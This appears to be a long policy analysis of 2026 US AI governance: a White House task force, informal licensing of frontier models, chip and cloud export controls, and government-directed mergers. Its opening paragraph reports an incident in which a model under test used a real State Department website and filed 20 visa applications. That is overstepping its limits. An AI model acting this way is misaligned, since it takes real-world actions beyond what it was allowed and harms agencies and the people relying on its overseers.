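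Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which some reports call a task force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but within days it told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A disclosure by Anthropic prompted this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them.

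The force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a vice chair and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took on the job of building a system for labs to report breaches and jailbreaks. The next day the NSA and two other agencies published incident-handling practices, which are also voluntary.

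One idea from October could affect the number of AI firms. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others work with the industry. American stockbrokers already have a self-regulatory body, and a firm generally has to join it before it can deal with the public. If AI firms also had to join theirs, the six signatories could set the entry conditions for their future competitors. Nothing public shows that Clayton plans to make membership compulsory.

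The task force has produced little since November. On 4 November Michael promised a public list of every law that applies to AI labs "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. There is no sign that the list appeared on that schedule. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a separate task force, which does not review models. Its job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving advanced AI and to advise on legislation, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

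The most specific result came on 3 December, when officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord. None of the dates concerns government approval of a release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce how its controls will keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

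### Voluntary or not

Critics of several political persuasions call the result de facto licensing. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. He makes the same case in Lawfare and for the Center for American Progress, so the two pieces shouldn't count as independent voices. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* reached a similar conclusion from the right on 26 June 2026. Its author, apparently Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, had predicted at the signing that the voluntary programme would become involuntary. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also describes a de facto licensing scheme. The think tank Third Way claims in *Check Before Launch* that a standing government veto over which models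 reach the market is "already the status quo".

The administration's best evidence is the order's text. The White House also contrasts its approach with the Biden administration's, which it describes as top-down, and says that it works "hand-in-hand with American industry". Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, made the opposite criticism to Conner's, that companies could still release powerful models. Michael's defence is more political. He said in November that without a framework that reassures the public, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry.

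The export controls and the framework are legally separate, and the Congressional Research Service treats the Anthropic suspension as a different approach from the one in the order. Conner calls the controls a stark contradiction of section 3(c). That overstates the legal conflict, because the section's disclaimer never limited the Commerce Department's other powers. His argument is much stronger as a description of how companies would react. A developer that had just watched a competitor lose its two newest models would take a request from the same government seriously, whichever statute it relied on.

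OpenAI's reason for agreeing remains uncertain. Altman's post is good evidence that the company would have launched openly if the government hadn't asked it to wait, but it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed out of fear of an export order. OpenAI also held a Pentagon contract, and it may have thought the security concerns were reasonable. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

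Companies may also have reasons to take part without any threat. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter by hightechir, notes that the benchmark is classified, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the trusted partners, which makes participation commercially valuable. The newsletter quotes a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that labs will probably join "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". It also considers that the framework could become irrelevant because nothing forces developers to use it.

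The term "de facto licensing" fits June and July well, because two developers waited for approval that no statute explicitly required. It is harder to apply to later months, because the documented cases all fall between 12 June and 8 July. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has held back another model.

Developers themselves had proposed compulsory testing that June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, compares their plans. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the evaluators couldn't block a release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Anthropic's plan of 10 June, which borrowed from the way the government certifies aircraft, would let the government block or reverse a deployment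 that fails its tests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline without a published test.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | No | The order gives no such power |
| Export order to Anthropic | Yes | Yes, by barring foreign nationals |
| White House Accord | No | No |
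| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Yes, if the model fails its tests |

A licensing statute would normally have set the standard Anthropic had to meet, a time limit for the decision and a route of appeal. Khan notes that a body revising binding rules has to consult the public and give reasons for each change. A company asked to cooperate voluntarily has none of these protections, and their absence also leaves officials room to treat competitors differently. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. The order is unpublished, so it can't be used to confirm or rule this out.

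### Did any developer leave?

There is no evidence that these measures reduced the number of frontier developers. All five American frontier developers sent representatives to the meeting on 3 December. In mid-November, *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that week.

The known delays affected OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest and third-largest of the five by compute in use. If the delays changed the balance at all, they probably helped the other three a little. Anthropic lost more than OpenAI, because its suspended models went offline completely, while OpenAI could still serve its partners. Anthropic was also replacing its best model quickly. Fable 5.2 went on sale about five months after the suspension, so the 18 days offline were more than a tenth of that time. But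 the order covered only two models, and Anthropic could keep selling its older ones.

Like a suspended licence, such an order would most hurt a newcomer with a single model. A newcomer with no staff in Washington and no existing relationship with the officials involved would also be less likely to resolve the order quickly. No such company is known to have received an order or a request to wait. Any discouragement would affect companies that never reached a launch, and neither the government nor the labs publish anything that would reveal it.

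The trusted partners are mainly users of the models, so early access gives them an advantage over other users but doesn't directly change the number of developers. A security company that gets GPT-5.6 two weeks before its rivals can find and fix its clients' weaknesses first. The names of OpenAI's partners are not public, though the Foundation for American Innovation describes them as a small set of US companies. Foreign customers and smaller American ones presumably waited until July. If the partners included companies that also build models, the preview would have given some developers an early look at a competitor's work, but there is no evidence either way.

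## Licensing compute providers and controlling capacity

The Commerce Department had required licences for exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, well before it used export law against Anthropic's models. Controls on hardware take effect earlier than controls on models, before a developer has anything to release. Hardware controls can consolidate the industry by reducing the number of companies that own compute, or by cutting off developers that have to rent it.

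### Four control points

A compute provider buys chips, gets permission for a building, connects it to the electricity grid and rents out whatever capacity it doesn't use itself. Governments can intervene at each step.

A government can require a licence for each sale of chips to a compute provider, cap how many one buyer or country receives, or allocate the supply itself. South Korea, for example, has picked the companies that operate publicly funded chips, and the Defense Production Act might let a US president decide whose orders chipmakers fill first. Sales are a good point to control because few companies make the chips. Control weakens once the chips are delivered, since owners can resell or smuggle them.

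Officials can use data-centre permits to refuse a site, limit its size or make companies compete for a fixed amount of capacity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four of more than 20 bidders. The winners were Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a joint bid by AirTrunk and ByteDance, all large companies. Existing data centres kept running, so the number of providers didn't fall.

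A government or grid operator can control a site's electricity by approving each connection, limiting the power the site may draw, or choosing whom to connect first. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. That fee is trivial for a data centre. The 2026 pause on grid approvals in Texas restricted companies much more, because they can't pay to avoid it unless they build their own power supply. A pause also leaves existing connections in place, which gives owners of sites that already have power an advantage over newcomers. A company in a hurry may then prefer to rent or buy a connected site, as Anthropic did when it rented the whole of Colossus 1.

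The last control point is cloud rental. A government can license cloud providers, require them to check their customers, cap the compute they rent to any one customer, or reserve part of their capacity for chosen users. These controls still work after the chips are installed, and a provider can cut off a customer within minutes.

### How the form of a limit changes who can grow

Suppose four providers, A to D, own 400, 300, 200 and 100 thousand chips, and each wants to double its holding within a year. A fifth company, E, owns none and wants 100 thousand. The table compares the uncontrolled outcome with three rules. The flat cap limits each company to 500 thousand chips. The proportional cap lets each company grow by at most half. The licence lets its holder buy more chips, but only A and B can meet its security conditions.

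| Provider | Now | No control | Flat cap | Proportional cap | Provider licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 800 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
| B | 300 | 600 | 500 | 450 | 600 |
| C | 200 | 400 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| D | 100 | 200 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| E | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (thousand chips) | 1,000 | 2,100 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| HHI | 3,000 | 2,744 | 2,457 | 3,000 | 3,633 |

The flat cap and the licence allow the same total capacity, but the licence leaves it more concentrated. Under the flat cap, A and B stop at the limit and everyone else grows as planned. Under the licence, A and B double in size while C and D do not grow, and the HHI rises by more than 600 points even though no company has closed. C and D would then be obvious takeover targets.

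The proportional cap is neutral among the four existing providers because it leaves their shares unchanged. But it shuts out E, which starts with no capacity and so has a cap of zero. A regulator that wanted new providers would have to give them a starting allowance.

The example assumes the rules work as written, but A could split its data centres among subsidiaries to get round the flat cap. The rule would therefore have to count all companies under one parent together. A very low flat cap would also prevent any single provider from hosting a frontier training run.

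### China's data-centre approvals and national network

China has tried to control data-centre building after a boom that its governments helped to create. In July 2025 Reuters described thousands of centres backed by local governments, many of them built in the hope that the state would buy their output. An official at a government think tank said that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. State investment rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents reviewed by Reuters. Four Reuters sources put utilisation at around 20 to 30 per cent.

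The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning body, began a nationwide review in 2025. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. Conditions for new projects include a minimum utilisation rate and a computing power purchase agreement, in which a customer commits to buying capacity before the centre is built. Reuters's source did not give the exact thresholds.

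These conditions probably favour established providers. A large cloud company or a state telecoms operator already has customers, while a newcomer has to persuade someone to sign for a data centre it hasn't built. The ban on small projects excludes one group of future owners, but nothing reported in 2025 shows officials closing or merging existing centres. More than 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months before the report, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Some of those cancellations came before the review, and low returns may explain many of them.

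To put the idle capacity to use, China's industry ministry worked with the three state telecoms companies on a network through which customers could buy computing power from centres around the country, with standardised connections due by 2028. Zhu (2025) reported in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* that ten provincial-level regions had joined by August 2025 and that all 31 were due to join by 2028. The platform then had more than 100 providers and more than 1,000 registered business users. Central and local governments, state-owned companies and private investors set it up together.

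The network centralises scheduling but leaves ownership of the computing centres unchanged. A customer states how much computing it needs, and the platform finds a centre to supply it. The centralised scheduling was far from complete in 2025. Many western centres had missed the target for response times, and the mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips made it hard to move work between sites. Whoever runs the schedule could still gain power over small providers by deciding which of them get customers.

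By June 2026 officials were putting more emphasis on competition. Zhang (2026), in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, quotes a commission spokesperson who said market forces would play a "decisive role" in the network. China had 1.882 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, 2.5 times the figure a year earlier. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100 at the 16-bit precision common in AI. If the official count uses that precision, the total equals about 1.9 million H100s. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, although the official count may include older chips and centres that Epoch AI's method misses.

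The review didn't stop construction. Capacity was 788,000 petaflops in June 2025 and more than doubled in the following nine months. The available figures support the view that China now plans its compute more centrally, but they don't break the growth down by owner, so they can't show whether fewer companies own it.

### The American chip licence and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the main threshold as a TPP of 4,800, with a lower one for chips that pack their computing power densely. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*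 (2026).

To export a controlled chip to a restricted destination, the seller applies to BIS for a licence and names the buyer. Officials review the application under a policy set in advance, which may be to presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. The policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself, because presumed approval makes the requirement mostly paperwork, while presumed denial makes it close to a ban.

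The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), would also have extended this chip licensing to the whole world. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains the rule's three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies would have kept almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under US arms embargoes, along with Macau, would have faced presumed denial of licenses. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Singapore and several EU members, would have had capped access.

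The text of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave each country in the middle group 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the score of one H100 gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

That is about a sixth of the compute in Colossus 1. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and refuse applications after that. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to double its allocation, or about 99,800 H100s. The cap was set by performance rather than number of chips, so a buyer of newer hardware would get fewer units. The 790 million TPP allocation equals about 21,900 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

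Companies could avoid the country cap by getting their own authorisation. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds. One, the "national" authorisation, let a data-centre operator build in one country up to a set limit that rose over time. Any operator based outside the embargoed countries could apply for it.

| End of period | Cap per company, per country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
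|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set these caps about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The "universal" authorisation was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. It set no fixed limit on the number of chips, but operators had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American operators also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

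The rule therefore combined the flat cap, the proportional cap and the provider licence, and would probably have favoured large operators in the middle group of countries. By 2027, one company with a national authorisation could have held over six times a country's whole chip allocation in that country. Google, with roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, could have placed about 350,000 in a single country under the 7 per cent limit. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips under either authorisation did not count against the country cap. A company without one had to share the remaining allowance with every other buyer in the country.

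Small buyers could each import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence or any effect on the country cap. That would be enough for a university or a modest AI company, but not for a new rival to the big cloud providers. To grow much further, a company would need an authorisation. The conditions, most of which imposed fixed costs, included meeting the security standard that US agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, a yearly outside assessment, windowless server rooms, and either a guard patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

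None of this happened, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, when most companies would have had to start complying. Industry and allied governments had objected to it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The older licence requirements stayed in force for about 40 countries and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The country and company caps lapsed, though BIS didn't formally remove them until November 2026.

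### Selling chips to approved Chinese buyers

Chip licensing can also give selected buyers access to an otherwise closed market. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

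The Commerce Department then approved about two dozen Chinese companies as H200 buyers or server assemblers, Lau and colleagues report. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so delivering all the approved chips could have nearly doubled that stock.

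Tencent's approvals covered 150,000 chips and Alibaba's 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. A Chinese developer without an approval would have had to rent from one of these companies or use weaker domestic chips. But no approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore identified favoured buyers but, so far as the licensing records show, gave them no additional computing capacity.

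### The November 2026 rule on overseas rental

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China, according to National Law Review. On 19 November 2026, BIS tried to close this route with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

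Exporters of controlled chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that rents out more than 12 million TPP of compute (758 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. BIS treats data centres that share work as a single system and counts their combined access. It will decide applications case by case.

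The threshold is low for a measure aimed at advanced AI, since 758 H100s would take around 11 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore also restricts smaller training runs, experiments and the everyday running of models for users. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which helps Chinese shopping and social media companies.

Sellers must find out how a data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese or other covered owners control any of them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if the operator later rents them to covered companies. Operators that were already above the threshold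 must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

The clearest push towards consolidation is in a separate part of the rule. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. BIS justifies the difference by citing the risk that chips sent to these countries will end up in China. The difference favours American cloud companies, which already own most of the world's AI compute.

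The advantage is limited because American operators have no exemption from the rental rule in their foreign data centres, and a local company may still get a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists important questions that the rule leaves open, including which factors officials will weigh and what happens to an operator whose application is still undecided after 90 days. The United Arab Emirates has better terms than the five countries, since BIS presumes approval for most advanced chips going there and some named entities need no licence.

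The rule's legal basis may not fully survive a challenge because, as with the order against Anthropic's models, it is unclear whether selling a computing service is an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS has a stronger argument for this rule because the rule applies to physical chips that BIS already controls and treats a change in their use as a transfer. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the compute, but many operators had understood that rule differently.

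On 23 November the Commerce Department went further and put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist, including the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed. A blacklisted provider can't easily replace or expand its American hardware, which could force it out of the market entirely, though it is too early to tell whether it has. Members of Congress were also trying to add tougher chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them.

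### Checking customers at cloud companies

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers. The scheme is modeled on how banks verify their clients' identities and report suspicious clients. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers and adjust it as training methods changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases.

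Egan and Heim argue that controlling cloud access is more precise than restricting chip sales. A licence for 10,000 chips gives the buyer their full use for years, while a cloud company can allow a foreign customer a small amount of compute and suspend access when something looks wrong. Controlling cloud access is less restrictive than licensing because it doesn't by itself determine who may train a model, but it would give a licensing authority most of the information it needed.

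*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers secure the hardware and models, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules by restricting or ending access. The paper argues that providers can do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. They already know how many chips a customer has used and for how long, and the pattern of use can help distinguish training a large model from serving a finished one.

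A provider can calculate an upper limit on the computation used in a customer's training run. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a customer that rents 10,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) can perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold. The customer could still have passed the threshold by also using a second provider, so an authority would need to combine reports from all providers, including those abroad.

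In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. The November 2026 rule now requires a narrower check, for ownership by Chinese and other covered companies, and places the first duty on the seller of the chips.

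Customer checks are another fixed cost that could favour the big clouds, but a high threshold reduces this problem because few small providers host customers of that size. Confidentiality is a harder problem because Google competes with Anthropic and also rents it compute. If Google had to monitor large customers, it would learn more about Anthropic's training, and if it had to enforce the rules, it could cut Anthropic off. An independent regulator could decide when to suspend a customer, with the provider only carrying out the decision, and could restrict what the provider's staff who develop its models may see.

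Rules that cover only rented compute would also affect frontier developers unevenly. They would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google and Meta could train models on their own machines with no outside provider to report them. To cover those companies, a government would have to require owners to report their own training runs, and it would then depend on the companies' records or on inspectors inside the data centres.

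## Directed mergers: the legal routes and what followed

In a directed merger, the government chooses which firms combine. Licensing can lead to mergers without the government choosing the buyer, as when a compute provider that can't get a licence to expand sells itself to one that can. Ordinary merger law gives governments almost no power to direct a merger, so those that wanted a particular one have acted as the firms' owner, lender or customer, or have passed a special law.

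### What merger law allows

Merger law lets a government review deals that firms have already made. Firms above a certain size notify the competition authority, which clears the merger, clears it on conditions such as the sale of a division, or tries to stop it. The authority can't start a merger between unwilling firms.

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, with no exception for mergers the president thinks are good for the country. If the White House wanted two frontier developers to merge, the federal agencies could disregard their own guidelines and let the deal through, but state attorneys general could still sue under the same act. Even in defence mergers, the Pentagon only advises, and the antitrust agencies decide whether to sue. Higbee, Petkoski and colleagues (2019) describe the Pentagon's Office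 of Industrial Policy as its acquisition chief's main adviser on antitrust reviews.

The European Commission reviews the largest mergers in the EU and judges them on competition. Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states protect other interests, including public security, media plurality and the soundness of banks. Under this exception, a member state can restrict or forbid a merger that the Commission has cleared, but it cannot approve one that the Commission has blocked. In 2019 the Commission stopped Siemens and Alstom from combining their rail businesses, although the French and German governments wanted a European champion. The draft guidelines of April 2026 would give more weight to scale and resilience, but firms would still have to propose the deals themselves.

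National rules for smaller deals sometimes give ministers more discretion. Germany's economy minister can authorise a merger that the cartel office has prohibited, and did so in 2002 for the energy company E.ON's takeover of Ruhrgas. British ministers can intervene to protect media plurality, financial stability or the ability to fight a public health emergency, and a separate law covers national security. In October 2008 the government added financial stability to these grounds and used it to clear Lloyds TSB's purchase of the failing bank HBOS, although the Office of Fair Trading had warned of a substantial loss of competition. Ministers had encouraged the deal, but the two banks agreed it.

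China's Anti-Monopoly Law also lets the market regulator clear an anticompetitive merger that serves the public interest. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* lists new guidelines, in force since 15 December 2025, for mergers between firms that are not direct competitors, such as a chipmaker and a server maker. The guidelines set market-share thresholds for screening deals and a three-step test of the effect on competition. But when Beijing wants two state-owned companies to merge, it relies on its ownership of them.

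Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives American firms some protection from antitrust law, though not for merging. Officials bring competitors together to draw up a voluntary agreement that helps national defence. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably serve the purpose. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it. A participant sued under antitrust law can plead the agreement as a defence, but only for acts within its terms. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement so that makers and distributors of medical supplies could coordinate during the pandemic, and all of them remained separate firms. Section 708 would be a poor legal basis for a merger of AI developers, because a merger transfers ownership permanently and these agreements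 expire.

The four cases in the table show what governments have done instead.

| Case | The state's role | Who decided | Legal basis | Firms before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Rare Earth Group, 2021 | Owner | The State Council, China's cabinet | State ownership | Six large groups to four |
| Hyundai and LG Semicon, 1999 | Lender | LG, under pressure from the government and banks | Loan contracts and a nominally voluntary agreement | Three Korean memory-chip makers to two |
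| US defence mergers, 1994–1997 | Customer | The companies, with Pentagon encouragement | Ordinary merger law | 51 prime contractors to 5, counted over about 30 years |
| Conrail, 1976 | Legislator | Congress | Two special statutes | Six bankrupt railways to one |

### The state as owner: China's rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China produces most of the world's supply. In 2011 the State Council ordered a crackdown on illegal mining and pushed for mergers. IHS Markit's *Rare-earth metal conglomerate forms in China following merger of 24 companies* describes the first results. A northern group absorbed five mining firms in 2014, and a southern group formed from 24 companies in April 2015.

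Beijing consolidated its rare earth producers largely to control prices. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Rare Earth Metals Consolidation and Market Power* (2022), the government moved from limiting exports to limiting output and gathered many companies into six state-owned groups, expecting fewer sellers to bargain harder with foreign buyers. The Baker Institute's *Of Chinese Behemoths* adds other long-standing aims, including less wasteful production and common environmental standards in mining.

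In December 2021 the state combined the rare-earth businesses of three of the six groups. IEA's *SASAC announcement on the establishment of China Rare Earth Group* (2022) records that the companies proposed the merger and the State Council approved it. Since the state controlled the companies, their proposal is weak evidence that their managers wanted the merger. According to S&P Global (2021), SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's stakes in companies, took 31.2 per cent of the new group, the three contributing groups took 20.3 per cent each, and two research companies took the rest. No outside shareholder could veto the plan.

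The number of large rare earth groups fell from six to four, and by 2024 the government was giving mining quotas to only two. The new company had about 30 per cent of China's output, according to The China Project's *More consolidation for China's rare earths industry as Beijing seeks geopolitical leverage*. Caixin Global's *China Minmetals Confirms Merger That Will Form Rare Earths Behemoth* (2021) reported that the company's share of the scarcer heavy rare earths could exceed two-thirds.

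The merger's effect on prices is much harder to determine, because the state already set the industry's output by quota. China's mines produced 120,000 tons in 2018 and 168,000 in 2021, before the new group had begun to operate, and the quota reached 270,000 tons in 2024. Consolidation therefore didn't reduce output, but it probably made rules easier to enforce, since officials now have to watch two groups instead of dozens of companies.

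### The state as lender: Hyundai and LG Semicon

In 1998, as South Korea recovered from a financial crisis, its government wanted the chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates, to stop duplicating each other's businesses. President Kim Dae-jung's programme of business swaps between them became known as the Big Deal. The Financial Services Commission's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (1998), dated 7 December, calls the swaps voluntary and gives the creditor banks a role in them. Under the agreement, LG would also cut its affiliates from 53 to about 30, and SK from 42 to about 20.

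The main swap in electronics was to merge the memory-chip businesses of Hyundai and LG under Hyundai's control, but LG resisted. At the turn of the year, LG Semicon's creditors unanimously froze new loans and agreed to discuss calling in existing ones. Computable's *Banken weigeren kredietverlening aan tegenstribbelend LG Semicon* (1999) reports that the head of the Commercial Bank of Korea, the largest creditor, openly said this was because the company was not cooperating with the merger.

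LG Semicon owed an estimated $3.9 billion. Newlands, a journalist who covered the merger, describes the banks as government-controlled. Within days LG agreed to sell. The government did not need a law to force the sale, because the company couldn't run for long without credit. Several of Newlands's sources in Korea believed that the government had also promised LG something valuable in return.

The agreement to sell left the price and the workers' position unsettled. Computable's *LG Semicon ligt toch weer dwars* (1999) reported that LG demanded cash and job guarantees of at least five years for all 9,600 employees. By late January the industry minister had stepped in, and Tech Monitor warned that every extra week of fighting damaged the industry the merger was meant to strengthen. The workers then rejected a job-security accord and threatened to strike, while engineers were leaving in what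 Newlands called a brain drain.

Tech Monitor reported when the purchase closed that Hyundai had paid LG $2.2 billion and expected to save as much as $6 billion over five years. The deal still needed clearance abroad, and the European Commission reviewed it under the EU's ordinary rules. The Commission's *Merger Procedure Article 6(1)(b) Decision* is named after the provision for clearing a merger without an in-depth investigation. The programme's other large swap, in which Samsung would have given up its car business to Daewoo, collapsed.

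The combined company began operating in October 1999. Its launch statement (SK hynix, 1999) cites a forecast that the company would lead the world memory market. The statement lists each of the two businesses as having 20.8 per cent of the 1998 market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, but that is probably their combined share. A year later, SK hynix (2000) said the merger had been necessary for survival after years of oversupply and falling prices.

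Prices fell again in 2001, and the company, renamed Hynix, nearly failed under its debts. The government favoured a sale to the American chipmaker Micron, but Hynix's board rejected it in 2002, according to InternetNews' *Micron Hynix Deal Dead*. The creditors had to keep the company alive. It recovered and launched a $1.9 billion share offering in October 2005. Leahy, in *Korea*, calls the creditors' gain a bonanza from "a deal that they never even wanted".

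The SK conglomerate bought control of the merged company in 2012, and SK hynix is now a leading maker of the fast memory used in AI chips. The forced merger should not be credited with that success, because the company first came close to bankruptcy and its later recovery owed much to creditors who wrote off or converted their loans. Without the merger, one or both of the chip businesses might have failed in 2001, or one might have sold itself on better terms, and there is no way to know which.

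### The state as customer: American defence contractors

In 1993, as US defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, deputy defence secretary William Perry invited industry executives to a dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper, and urged them to combine because the Pentagon could not keep all of them in business. The Pentagon had no power to order a merger, but it let merged contractors charge some of the cost of closing plants and moving staff to their government contracts, provided it expected savings.

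Four large mergers followed between 1994 and 1997. Northrop bought Grumman, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, stopped Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

In 2022 the Pentagon itself described consolidation among its contractors as a risk. According to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security* (2022), the department counted 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors in the 1990s and 5 by 2022, and three sources supplied 90 per cent of missiles. In February 2022 Lockheed Martin abandoned its purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, after the FTC sued to block it.

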